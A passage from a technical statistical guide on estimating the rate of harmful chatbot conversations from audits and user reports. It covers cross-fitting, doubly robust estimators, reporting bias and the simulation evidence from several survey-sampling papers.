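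In their results, most of the reduction in variance came from predictions that needed no training on the new labels. They repeatedly drew samples from the trial's records and revealed the outcome for only a tenth of the sampled people. Across fourteen outcomes, the fixed predictions reduced the variance by 19.6% on average. Using the revealed outcomes to rescale the predictions raised this to 21.0%. Richer models, which added worked examples, survey answers and further AI-generated features, reached 27.6%. Training would probably add even less for a model with only 80 harmful examples to learn from.

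### Why the estimate is unbiased

Poisson sampling selects each conversation independently, so the model for a given fold is independent of which conversations in that fold are audited. In their 2026 review, Dagdoug and Haziza use this to prove that the cross-fitted estimate is exactly unbiased. Given the trained model, Iᵢ/πᵢ still averages 1 for every conversation in the held-out fold, and the rest of the proof is the same as for a fixed rule. The result holds for any learning method and any audit size.

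A simple random sample is slightly different because its total is fixed. If 7,970 of the 10,000 audited conversations fall in four folds, the other 2,030 must be in the fifth. Given those counts, the chance that a conversation in the fifth fold was drawn (its conditional inclusion probability) is 2,030/200,000 = 1.015%, instead of 1%. An and colleagues prove that the estimate is exactly unbiased again if these probabilities replace the original πᵢ, provided that every fold contains at least one audited conversation.

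The operator can avoid the adjustment by dividing the audited and unaudited conversations separately, so that every fold gets exactly 2,000 audited and 198,000 unaudited ones. The conditional inclusion probability then stays at the original 1% in every fold. An and colleagues adapted this method from work on randomised experiments. In the stratified audit, the operator would divide the conversations this way within each stratum, putting 256 of the 1,280 flagged audited conversations and 1,744 of the 8,720 unflagged audited ones in each fold.

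This approach doesn't work for every sampling design. An and colleagues show that, after a random division into folds, the draws in different folds are independent given the counts only for one family of designs, which includes simple random sampling, Poisson sampling and a version of Poisson sampling with a fixed total. For stratified samples, they offer another valid method, which assigns each whole stratum to a single fold. But the model then has to make predictions for strata absent from its training data, so this method would be a poor choice with only two strata, flagged and unflagged.

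### What a valid interval requires

An unbiased estimate can still have a misleading confidence interval. To show that the interval is valid in large samples, both 2026 papers assume that the trained predictions converge to a fixed rule as the audit grows. That rule doesn't have to predict harm well, and the predictions can converge to it at any speed.

Write m̃ᵢ for the fixed rule's prediction. The cross-fitted estimate differs from the estimate based on the fixed rule by

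(1/N) Σ (1 − Iᵢ/πᵢ)(m̂ᵢ⁻ − m̃ᵢ), summing over all N conversations.

Each term multiplies the gap between the two predictions by a factor that averages zero. Training error therefore adds some noise to the estimate but no bias, and the noise becomes negligible as the gap shrinks. If the operator averaged the model's uncorrected predictions, the whole gap would become error in the estimate.

Earlier proofs had to limit how complex the model could be. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that cross-fitting makes such limits unnecessary, because each prediction comes from a model trained on other folds. But the speed of convergence matters when the probabilities of having a label also have to be estimated, as they do when only user reports carry labels.

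### How much difference it makes

An and colleagues tested cross-fitting with two folds on simulated populations of 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 units with 20 features each. They drew 20,000 simple random samples from each population, each containing a fifth of its units. The table shows their results for samples of 1,000 when the outcome depends nonlinearly on the features. The last two columns give the mean squared error as a percentage of the plain sample estimate's error, so a figure above 100% means the model made the estimate worse.

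| Learning method | Coverage without cross-fitting | Coverage with it | Squared error without | Squared error with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 94.1% | 94.7% | 102.5% | 105.9% |
| Random forest | 59.7% | 94.5% | 31.2% | 25.0% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 68.1% | 94.9% | 161.4% | 80.6% |
| Regression tree | 49.7% | 94.7% | 60.0% | 42.1% |

A regression tree sorts the data into small groups and predicts each group's average, and a random forest averages many such trees. Both fit their training data closely. Without cross-fitting, the computed variance was too low by 70% for the single tree and 60% for the forest, so their intervals were far too narrow. The bias was at most 1.7% of the true value, but that was enough to make the nearest-neighbour method worse than using no model. Cross-fitting reduced the bias to practically zero.

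Without cross-fitting, the random forest's estimate had no visible bias when the true relationship was linear, but its intervals covered the true value only 73% of the time. So an operator can't detect the problem by checking that the estimate looks reasonable.

Cross-fitting also makes estimates less accurate in small samples, because each model trains on less data. With samples of 200 and a nonlinear relationship, it raised the random forest's squared error from 45% to 60% of the plain estimate's. For linear regression, it raised the squared error at every sample size. Cross-fitting improved the intervals' coverage in samples of 200, from 91% to about 94% under the nonlinear relationship, but in samples of 1,000 the ordinary intervals were already nearly right.

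These simulations are good evidence that overfitting causes the narrow intervals and that cross-fitting fixes them. They are weaker evidence about coverage in an AI audit, because they sample a fifth of the population and their outcome is a continuous number, like an income, whereas a harm label is almost always zero.

### When the audit is a tiny share of all conversations

An audit of 10,000 conversations from a chatbot that handles a billion covers one in 100,000. An and colleagues assume that the sampled share approaches some positive number as the population grows. Any single audit covers a positive share, but the assumption does not establish whether their large-sample results are a good guide when that share is this small.

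The proof of exact unbiasedness doesn't use this assumption, so only the confidence interval is in question. For Poisson sampling, the formula for the noise from training gives a direct answer. Within one fold, Dagdoug and Haziza's argument implies that this noise has variance

(1/N²) Σ [(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ] (m̂ᵢ⁻ − m̃ᵢ)², summing over the conversations in the fold.

If every πᵢ equals n/N, the sum of this quantity over all the folds is at most the average squared gap between the trained and fixed predictions, divided by n. The noise in different folds may be correlated, but with five folds that can multiply the total by at most five. The bound therefore depends on the number of labels and how close the trained predictions are to the fixed ones, not on the share of the population sampled. The same argument works with unequal probabilities as long as no πᵢ is far below the average, which is another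 reason to set a minimum inclusion probability.

Chernozhukov and colleagues prove more generally that their intervals are valid in large samples whatever the ratio of labelled to unlabelled data, again without requiring the prediction model to converge at any particular speed. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, had already shown this for labelled shares that shrink to zero. Like the original prediction-powered inference, both papers estimate the harm rate of an unlimited supply of conversations instead of this month's rate. With a billion independent conversations and a harm rate of 1%, the two rates typically differ by about 0.0003 percentage points, which is negligible next to the audit's standard error of 0.1 percentage points. The theory for an unlimited supply is therefore a good approximation precisely when the audit is a tiny share of the traffic.

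Rare harm is a more serious problem. Suppose the trained predictions typically differ from the fixed rule by one percentage point, an average squared gap of 0.0001. At a harm rate of 1%, the variance of the labels is 0.0099, so training adds variance equal to only about 1% of the plain audit estimate's, or 5% at worst. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, the variance of the labels is only about 0.0001, so training could add as much variance as the plain audit estimate already has. Predictions can easily be off by a percentage point when the model is trained on one or two harmful examples.

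### How many folds to use

With two folds, each model in the running example trains on about 50 harmful conversations. Five folds raise this to about 80 and ten to about 90, so extra folds soon bring little benefit, while the computation needed for training keeps growing. Chernozhukov and colleagues used ten folds, as did Zrnic and Candès. Five or ten is a sensible choice for an audit with about 100 harmful conversations.

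Using one fold per audited conversation is riskier. Zrnic and Candès require the predictions to be stable, meaning that training on a different sample of the same size would change them little. With a fixed number of folds, these changes must shrink as the sample grows, but they can do so at any rate. With one fold per conversation, the number of folds grows too, so the changes must shrink fast enough to keep up, which is hard to verify for a complex model.

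The folds should also be balanced. An and colleagues tested a random forest with a sample of 200 and a linear relationship. With balanced folds, the forest's squared error was 68% of the plain estimate's. When they put 80% of the sample in one half of the population and 20% in the other, it rose to 111%.

The number of predictions needed depends on the version of the method. In the version described above, each conversation gets one prediction, so the operator needs a million predictions regardless of the number of folds. Zrnic and Candès divide only the labelled data into folds, then average all the models' predictions for each unlabelled conversation. With ten folds, that requires nearly ten million predictions, which could be expensive if the model is a large language model.

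### One split or many

A simpler alternative is to train on half of the audit and use the other half for the correction. This is valid because the model doesn't depend on which conversations are in the second half, but halving the number of labels in the correction doubles its variance. Using the model this way is therefore better than ignoring it only if it removes more than half of the variance. The best combination of reports and classifier in the previous section removed 24.4%, so a single split would give a standard error of 0.122 points, compared with 0.0995 without the model.

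Zrnic and Candès compared cross-fitting with a single split on satellite images of the Amazon, where they used between 319 and 957 field-checked labels to estimate how much forest had disappeared. Cross-fitting gave narrower intervals that also varied less across different random splits of the data.

The cross-fitted estimate depends somewhat on how the conversations are split into folds. An operator who tries several random splits and publishes the lowest harm rate will understate harm, even though each estimate is unbiased. The operator should either fix the split before anyone sees the labels or average the estimates from, say, 20 splits. Averaging keeps the estimate unbiased and cannot increase its variance.

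Sanguiao Sande and Zhang (2020), in *Design-unbiased statistical learning in survey sampling*, developed a related method that averages over many random training subsamples and is also exactly unbiased. Riaño notes that it requires retraining the model many times, and that valid confidence intervals for it are still an open problem. She also gives a practical reason to prefer one split, which is that statistical agencies usually want to trace a published figure to a single documented model that others can inspect. For an estimate based on one training subsample, she divides the variance into two parts:

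V = (variance over audits of the estimate averaged over splits) + (average over audits of the variance between splits).

This holds exactly for any learning method and any sampling design. In her simulations, including the second part restored much of the coverage lost by ignoring it, and bias in the estimate explained the rest of the shortfall.

### Keeping a user's conversations together

Whether to split by user depends on how the auditor drew the sample. If the auditor drew individual conversations, they can be assigned to folds at random, even if this spreads one user's conversations over several folds. A model may predict a user's held-out conversations well because it was trained on that user's other conversations. But this applies equally to the unaudited conversations in the fold, so the errors on the held-out audited conversations are still representative of the fold.

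If the auditor samples whole users, splitting each user's conversations across folds brings back the memorisation problem. Suppose the million conversations come from 50,000 users with 20 each, and the 10,000 harmful ones all belong to 500 users. The auditor draws 500 users at random, about 5 of whom have harmful conversations, and reviews everything they wrote. Suppose also that the features let the model recognise individual users. With five folds, about 16 of each audited user's 20 conversations are in the training data for any given fold, so the model labels the other four correctly. It predicts zero for users outside the audit. The held-out errors are all zero and the estimate is 0.01%, the same as without cross-fitting.

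Assigning all of a user's conversations to the same fold solves this. Training then uses no labels from users in the held-out fold, and the theory applies with users, rather than conversations, as the sampled units. The standard error must also treat users as the units, which means summing each user's held-out errors before computing the variance.

Splitting by user also makes sense if the operator wants to forecast next month's harm rate. Many of next month's users will be new, and testing the model on users whose data it was trained on would overstate its accuracy for new users.

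### Folds that contain no harmful conversations

With 100 harmful conversations in the audit, each of five folds is practically certain to contain some. With 20, the chance that at least one fold contains none is about 6%, and with 5 it is 96%.

A fold with no harmful conversations doesn't bias the estimate. Its held-out errors are all zero or negative, so its contribution to the harm rate may be below zero, but the folds that do contain harmful conversations make up for this on average. Dropping the empty fold, or reshuffling until every fold has a harmful conversation, would make the folds depend on the labels and break the independence that the proof needs. Some machine-learning software spreads the rare class evenly over the folds by default, which causes a subtler version of the same problem because one can then infer how many harmful conversations are in the held-out fold from the number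 in the training folds. The resulting bias is likely to be small, but the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased.

A model's training data may also contain no harmful examples, which makes some programs fail. An and colleagues require the model to return a usable prediction even when its training set is empty. The operator can meet this requirement by choosing a default in advance, such as last month's harm rate.

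If the audit contains no harmful conversations, cross-fitting won't produce a usable standard error. A model trained only on harmless examples will usually predict zero everywhere, so the held-out errors will also be zero and the operator will have to use the exact interval. If the audit contains only a few harmful conversations, a fixed model trained on reports and older audits is the better choice, because it can use every harmful example collected in earlier months and leaves all of this month's labels for the correction.

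## When only the user reports carry harm labels

In layout (b), the audit has no harm labels, so the analyst has to learn about harm from the reports and can use the audit only to learn the features of the whole log.

### The estimator

Write qᵢ = P(Rᵢ = 1 | xᵢ) for the chance that a user reports a conversation with features xᵢ, q̂ᵢ for the reporting model's estimate of that chance, and m̂ᵢ for the outcome model's prediction of harm. The estimator of Chen and colleagues is

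θ̂ = (1/N) Σ m̂ᵢ/πᵢ + (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − m̂ᵢ)/q̂ᵢ,

where the first sum covers the audited conversations and the second the reported ones. The audit estimates the average prediction over the whole log, and the reports supply the prediction errors. Each error counts for 1/q̂ᵢ conversations, as in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, except that the analyst has to estimate the probability.

Papers label the two samples differently, so anyone copying this formula from one should check which sample is which. Chen and colleagues call the volunteers Sample A and the random sample Sample B, as do Dai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks for Doubly Robust Estimation with Nonprobability Survey Samples*. Yang, Kim and Song (2019), in *Doubly Robust Inference when Combining Probability and Non-probability Samples with High-dimensional Data*, reverse the letters, as does Seaman (2025), in *Debiased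 machine learning for combining probability and non-probability survey data*. A π labelled A is therefore an unknown reporting probability in the first two papers and a known inclusion probability in the other two.

A hypothetical example shows how the estimator works. Of a million conversations, 200,000 concern health, and 4% of those are harmful. Of the other 800,000, 0.25% are harmful, so the overall harm rate is 1%. Users report 1% of the health conversations and 0.1% of the rest, whether or not they are harmful. The company receives 2,000 reports about health, 80 of them harmful, and 800 about other topics, 2 of them harmful. The harmful share of all reports is 2.93%, nearly three times the overall harm rate, because users are more likely to report health conversations, which are more often harmful.

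Suppose the outcome model does not use the topic and predicts 2.93% for every conversation. The audit part of the formula is then 2.93%. Among the health reports, the model predicts 58.6 harmful conversations and reviewers find 80. Each health report represents 100 conversations, so the difference of 21.4 adds 2,143 harmful conversations to the total. Among the other reports, the model predicts 23.4 and reviewers find 2. Each of those reports represents 1,000 conversations, so this difference subtracts 21,429. The net correction is −1.93 percentage points, which brings the estimate to 1.00%.

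The table shows the same calculation with a reporting model that also omits the topic and assigns every conversation the average chance of a report, 0.28%.

| Reporting model | Outcome model | Audit part | Correction from reports | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses topic | Uses topic | 1.00% | 0 | 1.00% |
| Uses topic | Ignores topic | 2.93% | −1.93 points | 1.00% |
| Ignores topic | Uses topic | 1.00% | 0 | 1.00% |
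| Ignores topic | Ignores topic | 2.93% | 0 | 2.93% |

Even if both models are correct, the standard error is 0.17 percentage points. Almost three-quarters of the variance comes from the reports on other topics, where about two harmful conversations represent 2,000. A labelled audit of about 3,600 conversations would be equally precise and need neither model.

### Why one correct model is enough

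Let m₀ᵢ be the true chance of harm for a conversation with features xᵢ. Over repeated audits, the first part of the estimator averages to the mean of m̂ᵢ over all N conversations, because the auditor knows the inclusion probabilities. In the second part, conversation i appears with probability qᵢ. Under ignorable reporting, its average error when it does appear is m₀ᵢ − m̂ᵢ, the same as for unreported conversations with those features. The second part therefore averages to the mean of (qᵢ/q̂ᵢ)(m₀ᵢ − m̂ᵢ). Adding the two parts and subtracting the mean of m₀ᵢ leaves the average error of the estimate:

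(1/N) Σ (qᵢ/q̂ᵢ − 1)(m₀ᵢ − m̂ᵢ), summing over all N conversations.

The first bracket is zero if the reporting model is right, and the second is zero if the outcome model is right. The product is therefore zero if either model is right, which is what double robustness means. The product was similar with the labelled audit, but its first bracket was zero by design.

According to Chen and colleagues, statisticians discovered this property in two steps. In 1994 Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao added an outcome model to weighted estimators and showed that this made them more precise when both models were right. In 1999 Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins noticed that these estimators also remain correct in large samples when one of the models is wrong.

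Chen and colleagues tested the property on a simulated population of 20,000, with about 500 volunteers and a random sample of about 1,000. Four features affected both the outcome and the chance of volunteering. In a typical setting, the volunteers' plain average was 28% too high. When the researchers left one feature out of the outcome model, an estimate from that model alone was 24.5% too high, while the doubly robust estimate was off by 0.05%. When they left it out of the reporting model instead, the estimate from weighting alone was again 24.5% too high, and the doubly robust estimate was off by 0.12%.

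They did not try leaving the feature out of both models. That would be the same as never having recorded it, and neither model could then correct for the other's error.

The confidence interval is less robust than the estimate. The usual variance formula assumes that the reporting model is right, and in the same simulations the intervals were too narrow when only the outcome model was right. Chen and colleagues recommend a method by Kim and Haziza that fits the two models jointly and gives a variance estimate that is approximately right if either model is. This method improved the intervals, especially when the features predicted the outcome well.

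### Estimating the chance of a report

If the analyst has the features of every conversation in the log, fitting the reporting model is an ordinary classification problem. The model predicts which of the N conversations users reported, and the analyst chooses its parameters to maximise the log-likelihood

Σ log[qᵢ/(1 − qᵢ)] + Σ log(1 − qᵢ),

where the first sum covers the reported conversations and the second covers all N.

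An outside researcher may have features only for the reported and audited conversations, so cannot compute the second sum. Chen and colleagues estimate it from the audit, replacing it with Σ (1/πᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ) over the audited conversations. They call the result a pseudo-likelihood. For a logistic regression, maximising it makes the expected number of reports with each feature, estimated from the audit, equal the actual number. In the example, the audit contains about 2,000 health conversations with a weight of 100 each, so the estimated number in the log is 200,000. The company has 2,000 reports about health, so the fitted chance that a health conversation is reported is 1%.

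Pooling the two samples and training a classifier to tell reported conversations from audited ones gives reporting probabilities that are far too high. The pooled data would contain 2,000 reported and 2,000 audited health conversations, which gives a probability of 50%. For other topics, 800 of the 8,800 conversations would be reported, which gives 9%. The ratio of the two probabilities is 5.5, when it should be 10. Weighting the reports by these probabilities gives a harm rate of 1.4% if the analyst divides by the sum of the weights, and 0.02% if the analyst divides by N. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, these two versions of the method were about 15% too high and 91% too low, even though the classifier used all the right features.

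The analyst can still use the pooled classifier by converting its output to odds. Yang and colleagues describe a method by Elliott and Valliant that multiplies the odds of being in the volunteer sample by the audit's inclusion probability. For health, the odds are 2,000 to 2,000, or 1, and multiplying by the audit's 1% gives the correct 1%. For other topics, the odds are 0.1, which gives 0.1%. If the inclusion probabilities depend on something outside the recorded features, the analyst also needs a model to predict them.

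Another simple approach is to train the classifier on the reports with a weight of 1 and the audited conversations with a weight of 1/πᵢ. This works with any software that accepts weights. It counts reported conversations twice, once as reports and once as part of the log, so the fitted reporting probability for health conversations is 2,000/202,000 = 0.99% instead of 1%. This error hardly matters for user reports, because they cover a tiny share of conversations. If users reported 20% of conversations, the fitted probability would be 16.7%.

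An operator with full logs doesn't need an unlabelled audit, because it can fit the reporting model to the whole log and average the outcome model's predictions over all N conversations. In the example, this would reduce the standard error only from 0.167 to 0.166 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the reports. The audit is useful when nobody can compute the features for every conversation, for instance because a language model has to read each one to assign a risk score, or when the company gives a researcher only a sample of its traffic.

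Both models can use only features that exist for reported and unreported conversations alike. This excludes the text of complaints, which may be the best guide to what went wrong, because an audited conversation has a complaint only if its user made one. It also excludes the report indicator, which was a useful predictor when the audit was labelled, because the indicator equals 1 for every conversation the outcome model is trained on.

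Chen and colleagues advise collecting features that predict both participation and the outcome. When there are many candidate features, the irrelevant ones make the estimate noisier. Yang and colleagues therefore first select the features that matter for either model, then refit both models on the combined set. That set should include features that affect only reporting, even though they may make the estimate less precise, because without them the reporting model would be wrong and could no longer compensate for a faulty outcome model.

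### What machine learning adds

Double robustness doesn't help when both models are wrong, and simple regressions often are. Harm might depend on a combination of topic and conversation length that a regression with separate terms for each cannot represent. A flexible learner can find such patterns but needs more data. If an estimate relies on only one such learner, its error also shrinks slowly as the data grows, and its confidence intervals can be badly wrong.

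Multiplying the two models' errors reduces this problem. The average error of the doubly robust estimate can be no larger than

(typical error of q/q̂) × (typical error of m̂),

where "typical" means root-mean-square. If the reporting probabilities are typically off by 10% and the harm predictions by 0.2 percentage points, the bias is at most 0.02 points.

Seaman uses this bound to derive a condition for valid confidence intervals. The product of the two errors must shrink faster than 1/√n, the rate at which sampling error shrinks. Here n is the number of clusters (such as users) in the random sample, or the number of conversations if the auditor draws them individually. The condition holds if both models' errors shrink faster than 1/n^(1/4). When n rises from 100 to 10,000, for example, sampling error falls by a factor of 10, but each model's error only needs to fall by slightly more than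 a factor of 3.2. One model's error may shrink more slowly if the other's shrinks fast enough to compensate.

This requirement is stricter than the one for a labelled audit because both learners have to converge to the truth. With a labelled audit, the outcome model could converge to any fixed rule, at any speed. Yang and colleagues point out that the usual theory for machine learning gives valid intervals only if both models are right. Their method allows one model to be wrong, but it relies on a logistic regression for reporting and a similar regression model for the outcome.

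The theory also assumes that the number of reports grows with the audit. If an operator makes its unlabelled audit ten times larger but still receives 2,800 reports, 82 of them harmful, the outcome model has no additional labels to learn from. With a standard error of 0.17 points, the bias could already be almost as large as the sampling error if reporting probabilities are typically off by 30% and predictions are off by half a point.

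Cross-fitting is needed here too, and the analyst must fit both models without the fold for which they make predictions. Seaman assigns whole clusters to folds, so everyone in a cluster is in the same fold, whichever sample they belong to. The analyst has to know the cluster of each person in both samples, but not whether someone appears in both. If the auditor sampled users, the company must therefore keep some form of user ID with its reports. When clusters have unequal inclusion probabilities, Seaman also leaves out about 1% of the random sample's clusters when fitting the reporting model, so that the fitted model contains almost no information about which clusters are in the held-out fold.

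Dividing errors by very small probabilities can push the estimated harm rate below zero or above 100%. Targeted maximum likelihood, which Seaman also adapts to this layout, can prevent this. It shifts the outcome model's predictions until their weighted errors in the reports add up to zero, then averages the shifted predictions over the audit. Shifting on the log-odds scale keeps every prediction between 0 and 1, and dividing by the sum of the audit weights then keeps the estimate in that range too. In large samples the result is equivalent to the doubly robust estimate.

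### A test in 24 scenarios

Seaman simulated a population of about 600,000 people in 1,000 clusters and created 400 datasets for each of 24 scenarios. The random sample had between 250 and 3,000 people, and the expected number of volunteers was 5,000, 1,000 or 500. In half the scenarios, simple regressions correctly described both the outcome and the chance of volunteering. In the other half, the regressions omitted a squared term and a combination of two features that affected both.

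The two flexible learners were XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, and the highly adaptive lasso, a regression that can fit curves and interactions. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean in four of the scenarios, for the version of the estimator that divides by the estimated population size.

| Simple regressions | Volunteers | Random sample | Simple regressions' coverage | Adaptive lasso, cross-fitted | XGBoost, cross-fitted | XGBoost, not cross-fitted |
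|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5,000 | 3,000 | 95% | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| Right | 500 | 750 | 93% | 90% | 88% | 84% |
| Wrong | 5,000 | 3,000 | 11% | 96% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong | 500 | 750 | 75% | 92% | 91% | 90% |

The worst coverage, 11%, comes from one of the scenarios with the most data. The wrong regressions had a bias of about 0.1 whatever the sample size. With 500 volunteers, the intervals were often wide enough to contain the true mean despite this bias, but with 5,000 they were narrow and often missed it. The cross-fitted learners removed nearly all of the bias with 5,000 volunteers, and their coverage never fell below 90% in any of the 12 scenarios where the regressions were wrong.

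Flexible learners did worse when there were few volunteers and the simple regressions were right. With 500 volunteers, their coverage fell as low as 87%, because some bias remained and the computed standard errors were too small. Cross-fitting made less difference here than in the simulations by An and colleagues. It had little effect on bias but improved XGBoost's coverage by a few percentage points in many scenarios.

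The simulation also shows how much precision is lost when the random sample has no outcomes. With 500 volunteers and a random sample of 3,000, cross-fitted XGBoost had a standard error of 0.070. If the random sample had recorded the outcome, its weighted average would have had a standard error of 0.035 and needed no volunteers or models.

The outcome in these scenarios was continuous. With a harm rate of 1%, 500 volunteers would include about five harmful cases, so a harm model trained on them would probably do worse. Seaman's volunteers also made their decisions independently of one another, given their features. When one person sends many user reports, this assumption fails and the intervals will be too narrow.

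In all 24 of Seaman's scenarios, the chance of volunteering depended only on recorded features, which is the most important limitation for harm reports. The results therefore show that machine learning can correct for regressions with the wrong functional form, but not that it can correct for people reporting a conversation because it harmed them. The neural network that Dai, Luo and colleagues use for the reporting model has the same limitation. It can represent a very complicated relationship between features and reporting, but harm is not one of its inputs.

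### When harm itself affects reporting

Now suppose that harm affects reporting, but the analyst has unlimited data and models with no estimation error. The reporting model learns P(R = 1 | x) exactly. Only reported conversations have harm labels, so the outcome model learns m*(x), the harm rate among reported conversations with features x, instead of m₀(x), the harm rate among all conversations with those features.

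The prediction errors in the reports now average zero, so the correction disappears and the estimate equals the average of m*(x) over the log. By the definition of conditional probability,

m*(x) = P(R = 1 and y = 1 | x) / P(R = 1 | x).

Subtracting m₀(x), which is P(y = 1 | x), gives

m*(x) − m₀(x) = [P(R = 1 and y = 1 | x) − P(R = 1 | x) P(y = 1 | x)] / P(R = 1 | x).

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of reporting and harm among conversations with features x. The bias of the estimate is therefore

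the average over all conversations of Cov(R, y | x) / P(R = 1 | x).

This is Meng's identity applied separately to each kind of conversation. The bias does not depend on the size of either sample, the number of folds or the choice of learner.

In the original running example, users report 10% of harmful conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones. If the recorded features predict neither harm nor reporting, the covariance is 0.001 − 0.00199 × 0.01 = 0.00098. Dividing by 0.00199 gives a bias of 49.3 percentage points, so the doubly robust estimate is 50.3% when the true rate is 1%. This equals the raw share of reported conversations that are harmful. Cross-fitting tests each model on held-out reports, but those come from the same self-selected users as the training reports.

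Even a perfect outcome model trained on other data would not help. Suppose last month's labelled audit produced a model that correctly predicts a 1% chance of harm for every conversation. Reviewers find that 50.3% of the reports are harmful, so the model's predictions for them are too low by an average of 49.3 percentage points. The formula adds this error to the 1% and returns 50.3%. Dropping the reports and using the model's predictions alone would be more accurate.

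A much weaker dependence of reporting on harm also biases the estimate. The odds of harm among reported conversations equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the reporting rate for harmful conversations to the rate for harmless ones. When harm is rare and this ratio is not too large, the estimate is therefore roughly the true rate times the ratio. The table assumes a true rate of 1% and no useful features. Its last column gives the size of a labelled random audit whose typical error would equal the bias.

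| Reporting rate for harmful conversations, relative to harmless ones | Estimated harm rate | Equivalent labelled audit |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.50% | 400 |
| 1.1 times | 1.10% | 10,100 |
| 1.5 times | 1.49% | 410 |
| 2 times | 1.98% | 100 |
| 10 times | 9.2% | 1 or 2 |
| 100 times | 50.3% | Less than 1 |

An estimate that takes its harm labels only from user reports can match the accuracy of the labelled audit of 10,000 only if harmful conversations are at most about 10% more likely to be reported than harmless ones with the same features, even before counting sampling error in the reports.

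Good features reduce the bias, but they have to be extremely good to bring the estimate close to the true rate. If the analyst uses the automated classifier that flags 2% of conversations and catches 60% of the harm, the estimate falls from 50.3% to 30.4%. A far better classifier might catch 99% of the harm and be right about 99% of the conversations it flags, leaving only 100 harmful conversations among the 990,000 it does not flag. But users are still a hundred times more likely to report these than harmless ones, so they make up 1% of the reports from that group, though only 0.01% of its conversations. The doubly robust estimate is then 2.0%, twice the true rate, while the share of conversations the classifier flags is 1.0%, which is correct.

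The result is worse if the company keeps only the reports that reviewers confirm as harmful. Every label in the file is then 1, so the outcome model predicts harm for every conversation and the estimate is 100%. Harmless conversations can't enter the file, so positivity fails along with ignorable reporting. Regulators' incident files and public incident databases have this structure. A company that wants to use this estimator must at least keep the dismissed reports and their labels too.

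### Why the data cannot reveal the problem

The user reports alone cannot determine the harm rate, and adding an unlabelled audit does not change that. The assumption that reporting is ignorable is still "not verifiable from the observed data", as Yang and colleagues say of volunteer samples in general.

Three checks may reassure an analyst without testing the assumption: whether the outcome model predicts harm accurately in held-out reports, whether the weighted reports match the audit on every recorded feature, and whether the doubly robust estimate agrees with estimates that use only one of the models. An estimate can pass all three and still be fifty times too high because reporting depends on harm. The checks can miss this error because each one compares reports with other reports or uses only recorded features.

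Chen and colleagues give a real example in their analysis of the Pew web panel. When they used only features recorded in all their surveys, such as age and education, the weighted, model-based and doubly robust estimates were very close. They then added the other features that the panel shared with the Current Population Survey, a large US government survey, including whether people volunteered. The estimated shares of people who took part in school groups and service organisations fell markedly. Chen and colleagues consider the new figures more reliable, since people who volunteer may also be more willing to join a web panel. The three methods had agreed earlier because none of them accounted for volunteering.

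For AI harms, the missing feature might be how upset the user was or whether they noticed a wrong answer. Operators rarely record either, and inferring them from the transcript with a language model will introduce errors.

### Where ignorable reporting could be plausible

The assumption is more credible when something other than the harm determines which conversations are reviewed. A company could prompt users for feedback after randomly chosen conversations and ask permission to review the transcript. Users would then no longer have to be angry enough to look for a report button. But they would still decide whether to agree, and someone who has discussed suicide may well refuse. If 30% of users agree after a harmful conversation and 20% after a harmless one, the ratio is 1.5 and the estimate is 1.49%. That is still about one and a half times the true rate, but much closer to it than 50.3%.

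If the prompt appears only when a conversation ends normally, people who close the window in distress never see it, so positivity fails for their conversations.

Another possibility is to label chats from users who allow the company to use their chats for training, since the company may be free to review them. Users choose this setting before the conversation, so their choice cannot be a reaction to what the chatbot says in it. People who leave the setting on may still use the chatbot differently from those who turn it off, so the features would need to capture differences in topic, age group and amount of use. If the company can read all the chats from users who leave the setting on, it should label a random sample of them, and it then needs the assumption only for users who opted out.

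Complaints about unrelated problems may also qualify. A user who reports that a reply loaded slowly is not reacting to its content, so the harm rate among such reports could be close to the rate among similar conversations. The analyst would need to include length as a feature, because long conversations may be both slower and more harmful. Reviewers would also have to label all of these conversations for harm, even when the user complained only about speed.

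## Measuring or bounding the effect of harm on reporting

An estimate built from user reports is biased to the extent that harm itself makes a report more or less likely. The operator can measure that effect with a labelled audit. Otherwise, the operator has to make an assumption about it, and the estimated harm rate depends heavily on that assumption.

### What a labelled audit reveals about reporting

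In the running example, the audit of 10,000 conversations should contain about 100 harmful ones, with user reports in the log for about 10 of them. The estimated reporting rate for harmful conversations is therefore 10%, with an exact 95% interval of roughly 5% to 18%.

The interval is narrower if reviewers have also labelled all the reports. They confirm 1,000 as harmful, and Kim and Tam's estimator gives a total of 10,000 harmful conversations, with a standard error of 944. Dividing 1,000 by 10,000 gives a reporting rate of 10% again, with an interval of about 8% to 12%. The reporting rate for harmless conversations is easier to estimate because almost every conversation is harmless. Dividing the 990 harmless reports by about 990,000 harmless conversations gives 0.1%, with hardly any error from the audit.

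The audit can also test whether reporting is ignorable, meaning that reported and unreported conversations with the same features are equally likely to be harmful. In the audit, about 10 of the 20 reported conversations are harmful, compared with 90 of the 9,980 unreported ones. If harm had no effect on reporting, the chance that at least 10 of the 20 reported conversations would be harmful is about two in a million billion.

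Weaker effects are much harder to detect. Suppose users sent the same number of reports but were twice as likely to report a harmful conversation as a harmless one. The average audit would contain 0.4 harmful reported conversations, compared with 0.2 under ignorable reporting. A test at the 5% level would reject ignorable reporting only if the audit contained at least two, which would happen in 6% of audits. Even if users were ten times as likely to report harmful conversations, the test would fail to detect the effect almost half the time. Either effect would badly bias an estimate based only on the reports.

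Labelling all the reports makes the test far more powerful. If users were twice as likely to report a harmful conversation as a harmless one, about 39 of the 1,990 reported conversations would be harmful, compared with the 20 expected from the audit's harm rate. The auditor would detect this difference about nine times in ten, but would still usually miss the effect if users were only 1.2 times as likely to report a harmful conversation.

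The comparison also has to be among conversations with the same features. In the health example from the previous section, harm was nearly three times as common in the reports as in the log, although reporting was ignorable within each topic. A test that left out topic would wrongly reject ignorable reporting. But dividing 20 audited reports among ten topics leaves only two per topic, which is too few for a test.

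The test is mainly useful for deciding whether to trust the reports in months, or for products, that have no labelled audit.

### Dividing reports by the reporting rate

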